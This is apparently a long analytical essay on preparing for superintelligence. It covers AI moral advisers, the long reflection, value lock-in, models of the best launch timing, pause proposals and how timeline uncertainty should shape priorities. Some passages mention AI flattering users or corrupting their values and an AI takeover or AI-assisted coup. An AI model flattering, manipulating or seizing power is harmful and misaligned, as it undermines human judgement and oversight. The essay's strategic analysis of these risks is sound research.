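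Even if the machine worked, people would live under decisions they might have reached through moral development, without having gone through that development. Yudkowsky thinks a person should act on a friend's supposed deeper wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because humans predict badly and like to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But a superintelligence would have far more power than a friend, and people would be much less able to check its reasoning.

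### How to judge an adviser nobody can check

No experiment can confirm a moral conclusion the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. Even so, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, estimates in *Can AI do philosophy?* that there is about a 60% chance people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models above most undergraduates at philosophy but below doctoral students, and describes two ways to improve them.

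One proposal is for each generation of AI to train a slightly better philosopher than itself. People can often recognise philosophy that is better than their own, so human philosophers could train the first such AI by grading its reasoning. That AI would grade the next one, and so on. But errors can build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that those standards survive ten generations is only about 60%. In an interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated grading would work as well as it needs to.

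The other proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as physics and forecasting, and then put moral questions to the ones that did best. But two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether the suffering of chickens matters, and we couldn't use their forecasting scores to determine which was right. Adelstein admits that good reasoning may not be enough without starting with the right moral intuitions.

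Both plans treat agreement among different AIs as a sign of truth. That is reasonable if the AIs reach their views independently, but if they all learned from the same human writing, they may agree because they share its mistakes.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, doubts that AI will be good at philosophy by the time people need it. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions. People could answer them in advance, figure out how philosophical reasoning works and program it into an AI, or have an AI learn it from humans. They could also stop technological progress while they think, or rely on obedient AI to protect careful people until they find the answers. Dai thinks each of these approaches is likely to go wrong in a competitive world.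 Companies spend much more on technical ability than on philosophical ability, because customers pay for technical ability.

In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the gap between technology and philosophy already exists, so the question is whether AI would make it grow faster. He suspected that it might not, because humans are good at technology but only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them in philosophy. An obedient AI could also help its users work out how to do philosophy well. Dai replied that working this out is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that was weak at philosophy wouldn't be much help, and that AI might meanwhile corrupt its users' values, on purpose or by accident.

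The evidence so far slightly favours Dai. AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics, but in METR's test, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The flattery experiments also show that an obedient, popular AI can worsen its users' moral judgement. However, Dai accepts a significant chance that a fairly good future requires less philosophy than he fears.

### The long reflection

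Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity should take its time. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It then works out what it really wants, in a period called the long reflection, before trying to achieve it. Ord suggests centuries or more for the second stage, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Humanity might lose little by waiting. If it could last a billion years, ten thousand years of reflection would take up 0.001% of that time.

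Ord wants people to be confident about their general direction before each step that could settle much of the future, such as genetically redesigning human beings, but he does not want to stop all change. He would also prefer the smallest set of international rules that could keep one or two countries from endangering everyone, rather than a single world state.

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that point the same way, rather than from a few bold decisions. For example, millions of people bought cars, and the world's cities were rebuilt around them without any government deciding that they should be. Undoing this would now be enormously expensive. In his view, preventing that kind of change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that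 merely prevented nuclear war. People would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

The post *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* replies that the dispute is really about values, since Hanson does not much care whether the future is good by present human standards. This may explain why he sees so little benefit in a long reflection, but it doesn't answer his argument, because someone who cares a great deal about present values should also worry about a world government that can forbid almost any change.

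Delaying fewer activities would help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until people have had time to decide how to govern space. Few organisations could launch such a probe, so governments could enforce the rule without controlling everyday life. The agreement would not stop ordinary culture from changing in the meantime, perhaps for the worse.

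Another objection, reported in *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that people can't eliminate almost all existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and human enhancement. These are the decisions they were supposed to make during the reflection. Ord's minimal rules might avoid some of these decisions. Even so, the reflection begins only once the danger is over, so it can't give people the wisdom they need to survive that danger.

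### Value lock-in

Hanson's endless reflection would be a form of value lock-in. Sincere reformers could cause lock-in, as well as tyrants. If the educated reformers of 1920 had been able to lock in their views, they might have locked in eugenics. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that people can't yet see.

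Values have so far been hard to make permanent because rulers die, supporters desert and children disagree with their parents. The table lists the mechanisms MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and the kinds of change each could stop.

| Mechanism | How values have changed until now |
|---|---|
| AI soldiers and officials who always obey | A ruler's supporters refuse orders or change sides |
| AI that stores a regime's values and copies them exactly | Successors think differently from founders |
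| Mass surveillance and reliable lie detection | Dissidents organise in secret |
| Technology that shapes preferences, including children's | A new generation rejects its parents' beliefs |
| Commitments that machines enforce indefinitely | Later governments repeal laws and leave treaties |
| A world government without rivals | People see other societies living differently |

Much can depend on who succeeds a dictator, as it did in Spain. In 1969 Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him and continue his regime. Franco died in 1975, and the new king helped bring in democracy instead, which an AI built to preserve Franco's values would not have done.

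Lock-in would end moral development because improvement requires people who can notice mistakes and correct them. This would do no harm if the locked-in values were perfect, but people can't tell whether their own values are. Most of those who defended slavery thought their views were correct.

Some lasting commitments are worth making, though. Two countries might program their automated armies to obey a peace treaty, so that neither could launch a surprise attack. But the same technology could hold them to a treaty that both had come to regret. A safer design would limit how long the commitment lasts, or let both sides cancel it together, but it would provide less security.

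### What people can't leave to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that building a superintelligence that does what people intend is not the only problem to work on now, because other grand challenges would arrive before any superintelligence could help, or would close off options that it could not reopen. A sceptic might say that nothing else will matter if people fail at that one problem, and that the superintelligence can solve the rest if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand will look wasteful once AI does it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology.

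A coup is the clearest case. A group might use AI much weaker than superintelligence to seize a country. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI has less to do if it is helping people who already have power than if it is taking over on its own. Similarly, AI may become good at spreading persuasive falsehoods before it becomes good at protecting people from them.

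Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of building it first and controlling everything, but could instead sign a treaty that guarantees it 20% of the world's power and resources whoever wins. Its average share is the same either way, but each additional gain matters less than the one before. If the value of a share grows with its square root, a 20% share is worth about 45% as much as having everything, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 20% as much, so the country should sign. Once it has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share, so the treaty must be signed before anyone wins and must bind the winner. Making such a promise credible is very hard, though AI might eventually help with that too.

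Other opportunities close because institutions are slow to change. Governments are setting the rules for autonomous weapons now, and early rules can last. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Politicians and company leaders usually serve for years, so many of those in office when superintelligence arrives will have started before anyone knew it was coming.

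People's choices now will also affect how useful later AI is. Developers can train an AI adviser to challenge its users or to flatter them, and governments can give many people access to the best advice or only a few. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models. New rules and secure systems could fix that fairly quickly. Getting leaders to listen will be harder. They could already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty or because they know them, and they may choose AI advisers the same way.

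## Would delaying superintelligence make the world readier?

If people can't become wise enough by the time superintelligence arrives, they could try to delay it. A delay would give researchers time to reduce transition risk, the danger people face once, when they move from one situation to another, such as by launching superintelligence. But it would also prolong background risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, such as the danger of nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons. People would have to face that risk without a superintelligence that might have helped to end it.

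### The safest time to launch

A simple model gives the best length of delay if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Let p be the risk that launching superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, s the rate at which safety work reduces p each year, and h the yearly existential risk from everything else. Assume that a successful launch ends the background risk. If people launch after t years, their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

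e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))

Here p₀ is the launch risk at the start. To find the best moment, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. Safety work removes launch risk at a rate of sp a year. Background risk destroys futures that would otherwise have had a 1 − p chance of surviving the launch, so it costs h(1 − p) a year. Waiting helps as long as sp is larger than h(1 − p). The two are equal when:

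p = h/(h + s)

If h is 0.1% and s is 5%, this threshold is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. A launch risk that starts at 10% takes about 33 years to fall that far. Waiting that long gives humanity a 94.9% chance of survival, compared with 90% if people launch immediately. The table shows results for different speeds of safety work, with the same starting risk and background risk.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival |
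|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 10 years | 9% | 90% |
| 2% | 37 years | 5% | 92% |
| 5% | 33 years | 2% | 95% |
| 20% | 15 years | 0.5% | 98% |

A long delay makes the most sense when safety work progresses fairly slowly. Faster progress makes a long delay unnecessary, and if progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the background risk.

The answer also depends heavily on h, the annual background risk, which nobody can measure. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% a century. If the true figure were 0.01% a year, the best wait would be 78 years, while at 1% it would be best to launch immediately.

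This creates a problem when different groups face different dangers. Suppose a government believes there is a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, and that superintelligence would protect it. It would accept a launch risk of up to about 17%, so it would launch at a risk of 10%, even though humanity would be safer waiting 33 years. Safety research could even make things worse, because cutting the launch risk from 20% to 16% would give this government a reason to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

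### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different answer by counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

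His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

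This is true whenever x is below 97%. The threshold falls to 33% if the new medicine adds only 20 years to people's lives.

People can also launch later, so Bostrom then works out the best time. Ordinary mortality now takes the place of the background risk h. If people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of death every year, that risk is 1/40, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the existential risk in the earlier example. In his model, people should launch once p has fallen to:

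(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the yearly risk after it. With his lifespans and s at 5%, the threshold is about 32%. A launch risk of 10% is well below that, so the best choice is to launch at once. Waiting 33 years would roughly halve the life expectancy of people now alive, from about 1,260 years.

The two models differ in whose interests they count. Waiting 33 years reduces the launch risk by eight percentage points. Among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, that is equivalent to saving about 660 million lives, but at the present rate about two billion people would die during the wait. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore prefer to launch now. But extinction would also prevent all future generations, so someone who counts them too should prefer to wait. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay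 could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

His model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the real figure is about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are young enough to have decades left. At that rate, the threshold today would be about 12% instead of 32%. Launching at once would still be best at a risk of 10%, but at 20% it would be better to wait several years.

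### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The table gives some of the best waiting times in Bostrom's basic model.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 36 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

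He then adds more realistic preferences. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also value each extra year less the longer they expect to live, the best wait is about a year.

So far the model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress is more likely to be moderate until developers have a system capable enough to launch, because before then they can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test the real system and use it to help with safety research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

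If he is right, the most valuable time to pause is just before launch, and a few months or years will usually be enough. In some of his scenarios, developing the system faster is even worthwhile because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 90% risk would fail most of them, but the tests would be poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. With such tests, developers should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

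The strategy depends on developers stopping when a launch would be most profitable and their rivals may be close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that tests help only if those in charge are willing and able to act on the results. He also thinks that any sharp change in death rates around the time of the pause is more likely to be a rise than a fall, for example because nearly superintelligent AI might help people make new bioweapons. That possibility is a reason to keep the pause short.

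### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where many readers criticized its focus on existing people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, commented that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. He also complained that Bostrom presents the surgery analogy as simply correct, without saying that it depends on a disputed moral view. Bostrom replied that he does not think this view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth examining separately. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

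Jan Kulveit, another reader, pointed out that even existing people care about more than their own lifespans, since they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He admitted that he had not addressed the wish for humanity to survive, which he left for possible future work.

That omission makes a large difference. One reader rebuilt the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life. The reader found a delay of at least four years in every case from Bostrom's table. So the case for launching quickly depends on people caring almost nothing about future generations.

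The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before taking such a risk. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can decide about surgery and still want an analysis of the odds. A long ban also raises a problem of consent. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. They might refuse to wait. But many people think killing someone is worse than failing to develop a cure in time, and by that standard a developer who risks everyone's life needs consent more than a government that delays the launch.

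Another reader pointed out a strange result of looking only at average lifespans. In the simple calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, yet the first is worse for future generations because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He had used the figure only to show when life expectancy would rise, and his later models take more into account. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance.

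His calculation assumes that everybody would get the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years instead of 1,400, and the 97% threshold would fall to 25%. Readers also complained that he ignored outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

He considers the possibility that medicine could extend life without superintelligence but doesn't estimate how likely that is. In one example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then do better to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit from a safer launch. He agreed with readers that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people at very low temperatures for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer.

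### Could faster growth make people safer?

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argue that slower progress is not necessarily safer. In their simplest model, the existential risk each year depends on how advanced technology is. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk by shortening the time people spend at dangerous levels of technology.

Suppose people face a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year until they develop good defences, which would take a hundred years at the present pace. The total risk is 18%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the defences would take fifty years and the total risk would be 9.5%. Stopping all progress at a dangerous level would make an eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, compare this to returning the world to 1924 again and again. Each repetition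 might be fairly safe, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century every time.

This argument helps only if technology eventually makes people safer, which the time of perils hypothesis also requires. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because richer societies can afford more safety. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend a larger share of their income on preventing one. Existential risk could then rise at first and later fall. Some economists think pollution follows the same pattern, which they call an environmental Kuznets curve.

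In the model, people can survive indefinitely only if doubling their income cuts the value of one more dollar by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a cut of about 65%, a common estimate in economics. In their example, existential risk is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

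The argument can fail in several ways, some of which they describe themselves:

- **The danger may come from the transition.** If every new invention carries a fixed risk, faster progress brings the same risks sooner and leaves the total unchanged. If doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the yearly risk, going faster makes a catastrophe more likely. A careless race to launch superintelligence could easily be such a case.
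- **Safety may not keep up with technology.** In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.
- **Governments may respond badly.** The model assumes that a planner makes good decisions about safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early version from 2019, objected that fear of rivals can lead even rich countries to spend heavily on dangerous technology.
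- **Only some technologies may speed up.** The result applies when everything that affects existential risk advances together. Faster AI with no faster progress in AI safety is a different case.

A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that the argument may fail if superintelligence makes the peak risk very high. In the simplest model, the height of the peak doesn't matter, because people have to pass through it sooner or later and should do so quickly. But the height does matter if people can use the time beforehand to lower it, for example by spending a larger share of their resources on safety.

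In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. Their result is a good argument against stopping all technological progress but a weak one against delaying superintelligence in particular, because people could pause work on the most advanced AI and still grow richer and develop vaccines.

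### What people would do with the time

In the timing model, time itself doesn't reduce the launch risk. The rate s depends on what people do, and if they do nothing, a 33-year delay just exposes them to a 3% background risk.

Part of the launch risk is technical, because developers may fail to give a superintelligence the right aims, and part is institutional, because someone may use it to seize power. Suppose the technical part starts at 6% and falls by 10% a year, while the institutional part starts at 4%. If institutions never improve, the best wait is about 18 years, and the launch risk is still 5% by then, most of it institutional. If the institutional part falls by 5% a year, the best wait is 26 years, and the launch risk falls to 1.5%.

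A delay probably would not improve people's motives, since surveys found almost no change in everyday decency over half a century. Shared moral views have sometimes changed within twenty years, but only after long campaigns. Institutions can change in months if a plan is ready. A short pause is therefore most useful for testing AI systems and adopting rules already drafted.

Biologists made good use of a research pause in the 1970s. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to contain the modified organisms. The US government issued guidelines in 1976. The scientists knew which experiments worried them and what would let them resume. An AI pause would need similarly clear conditions, such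 as tests that a system must pass and rules about who may control it. But the biologists faced much less commercial pressure than AI companies do, and they could contain their organisms with ordinary laboratory precautions.

One of Bostrom's readers objected that he writes as if people can become wiser only by building superintelligence. Weaker AI tools could help people reason and negotiate, and each improvement would make people less likely to take a foolish gamble later. This is the best case for a delay that stops only the most dangerous systems. If a ban also stopped work on the weaker tools, people would lose some of this benefit. The objection also suggests aiming for a much shorter period than the long reflection, since people would only need to become wise enough for the next step.

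### Proposals to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose the strictest kind of delay in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Bostrom describes it, they want a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better AI algorithms. The ban would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help people do it safely. The team would need decades to grow up and learn the subject, so the ban would have to last at least that long.

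Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mainly about the size of the risk, because they think doom is almost certain. In Bostrom's own model, a 99% launch risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 36 years even if only existing people count.

Their proposal is broad because if a ban covered only the largest AI systems while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. If AI prices kept falling 13-fold a year for three years, the same performance would cost about 2,000 times less, and far more people could afford it.

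Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong:

- Pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more.
- Badly written rules could create paperwork without reducing the danger.
- An exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military projects.
- Companies could move their work to countries that don't enforce the ban, or governments could cheat.
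- A system strong enough to enforce the ban could become a tool of dictatorship.
- A temporary pause could become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits.

The nuclear powers faced some of these problems. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded the most powerful bomb in history. Still, the three governments kept negotiating and signed a partial ban in 1963.

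One reader complained that most of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail and gives little reason to oppose one that works. Governments control nuclear materials without having created a worldwide dictatorship, and the reader thought that large data centres are no harder to control today. This is a fair reply to the claim that enforcement must lead to tyranny. But nobody can be sure in advance that a pause will succeed, so anyone who proposes one has to consider how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did.

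### Who could actually pause?

Bostrom thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. That might be enough for the first burst of safety work on a finished system, but not for a long delay.

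Voluntary pauses became less likely in 2026. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that pauses alone loses customers and influence, and superintelligence may arrive almost as soon if its rivals continue.

Stopping together could solve that problem, but it carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage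 companies from planning a pause together.

A law requiring every developer to pause would remove both obstacles within one country. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a law, even where it would forbid them to agree privately to pause. Foreign developers could still continue, so a longer pause would need at least the United States and China to take part.

Bostrom suggests that the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. The largest centres use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a small team working on better algorithms.

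## How should uncertainty about the time left shape priorities?

People have to decide what to work on this year without knowing whether governments will agree on a pause, or how much time is left without one. Two people could agree about every danger and still make very different plans if one expects superintelligence in three years and the other in thirty. The first would test the newest AI models, while the second might train teachers.

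### When is a year of work worth most?

Ord addressed this problem in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He first gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another danger was worse, that regulation mattered more than technical work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She could have achieved more by starting later, with better information.

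Other considerations favour working early. Course setting, which means finding out that a plan is wrong and changing it, is more useful early on. If a movement is training specialists for one particular danger when it needs people with general skills, each year of delay produces more of the wrong specialists. Self-improvement is also more useful the sooner it happens, since a student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. The same is true of growth, which means using work now to obtain more work later. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

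The last consideration is serial depth, which matters when the stages of a job have to follow one another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. If research on a danger has to go through many successive stages, people need to start it early. Ord was least sure of this point, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

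Ord concluded that people should build general capacity first and do most of the specific work later. Money, political influence and skilled supporters can be used against whichever danger proves most important, so they lose little value if people can't yet tell which one that will be. In a survey of experts at the time, the median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much if done early. He allowed for some early research on particular dangers, to find out whether they were real, to win academic respect and to keep supporters interested.

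Ord proposed spending about a decade on general work, which would have ended in 2024. That plan still looks reasonable if transformative AI arrives around 2038, his current median estimate. If Amodei's original window of 2026 or 2027 is right, the plan left two or three years for everything else.

### The case for preparing for early AI

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do specific work soon. Many people will have a chance to prepare if AI comes late, but only those already at work can prepare if it comes early.

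His argument relies on the idea that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Suppose the work needed is equally likely to be 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or 100,000 to a million. Increasing the total from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. The next 25 points take ten times as much work. An extra researcher-year therefore adds about ten times as much to the chance of success when the total will be 1,000 as when it will be 10,000.

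Cotton-Barratt counted AI as early if it came within 20 years and late if it came 20 to 70 years away. He compared the value of a little extra work on each problem by multiplying three ratios:

value of early work / value of late work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Subscript 1 stands for early AI and subscript 2 for late AI. The chance of having to face the problem is p, n is how useful present work on it is, adjusted for nearsightedness, and r is the total work it will receive before people need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because work is more useful where there is less of it.

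He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work on it was 1.5 times as useful, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

On these figures, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI was much less likely.

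This calculation assumes that work done today does not attract any more work later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model with the opposite assumption, that effort on each problem feeds its own growth until the deadline. It needs only the likelihoods and h, the amount of work people have already done on each problem:

value of early work / value of late work = (p₁/p₂) × (h₂/h₁) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

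Now work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

The models give different results because they treat scarcity differently. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on late AI and the total will reach 10,000 before the deadline. In the direct model, one extra year today is still one year at the deadline, or 0.01% of the total. In the growth model, it raises the total by 1% today and keeps it 1% higher, so by the deadline it amounts to 100 extra years. This growth exactly cancels the disadvantage of adding to a large total. Scarcity matters in the growth model only because people had done three times as much work on the late problem so far, which makes each extra year a smaller percentage increase. The growth model also leaves out nearsightedness.

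Both assumptions are extreme, and Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. The inputs were also rough enough that the direct model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimates he collected and 153 with the highest. He concluded only that neither kind of work is thousands of times better than the other and that early AI probably deserved more attention than it was getting. He suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely early dates because they don't want to look silly. If early AI has a 1% chance, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will almost certainly seem to have wasted them.

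A ratio of 0.22 means that if AI comes within 70 years, there is an 18% chance it comes in the first 20. Early AI no longer looks that unlikely, so the table shows the result if early and late AI are equally likely and nothing else changes.

| Model | Early AI 0.22 times as likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value | 3.3 | 15 |
| Growth | 0.66 | 3 |

This is an illustration rather than a new estimate, because the other ratios have surely changed since 2015 too. Even odds are still a reasonable assumption, between Ord's current forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's, and they make early work the better choice in both models.

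The scarcity ratio depends a lot on how fast the field grows. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, an increase of 40% a year. If that growth continued, people would do 16 times as much work over ten years as over three. If the field stayed at 1,100 people, they would do only 3.3 times as much. Growth of 40% a year can't last long, since it would give AI safety about 27 million workers by 2055. The growth model is therefore least believable for very late AI, where it predicts the most work.

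### What would a saved future be worth?

In this debate, leverage means how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct. To set priorities, people have to multiply leverage by the probability of that timeline. The two timelines in the table are equally likely, so the 15 and 3 are ratios of leverage alone.

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor say they think such comparisons leave out how good the future will be if a catastrophe is prevented. Prevention is worth more if that future will be better. In their account, preventing an AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Improving that future, for example by preventing a coup, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

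They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they guess the chance of avoiding each of several ways the future could go badly without a takeover. Each chance in the table assumes that people have avoided the failures in the rows above it.

| Condition for a very good future | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
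|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80% / 87% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 99% / 97% / 96% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 20% / 14% |
| People reflect well and different groups can cooperate | 50% / 55% / 40% | 35% / 42% / 40% |
| All four | 21% / 27% / 16% | 4% / 7% / 4% |

Taylor reports 14% for the last 2045 figure, but her four estimates multiply to 16%, which doesn't change the order. Both authors rate 2035 highest. They fear that in 2027 AI would improve so abruptly that a company or a government could seize power, or that people would lock in hastily chosen values. By 2045 society would be better prepared, but they think China would be about as likely as the United States to lead in AI. They put the risk that a handful of people end up with nearly all power at about 50%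 if China gains a decisive lead, and much lower if the United States does.

By MacAskill and Taylor's unrounded figures, a future saved in 2035 is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one saved in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably could, since the risk is higher and few others are working on it. They think donors probably couldn't, because charities can't hire and train people fast enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. They conclude that work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years, with direct work best near the start of that range and funding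 best near the end.

Work to improve the future probably has the most leverage if there are more than ten years left. People would then be more likely to avoid a takeover, so their improvements would be more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% on a short timeline and 80% on a long one, the same improvement would be worth a third more on the long timeline. MacAskill and Taylor couldn't tell whether improvements would also be easier to make. Researchers would understand more by then, but those who worry about these problems might have lost the influence they now have at the leading AI companies.

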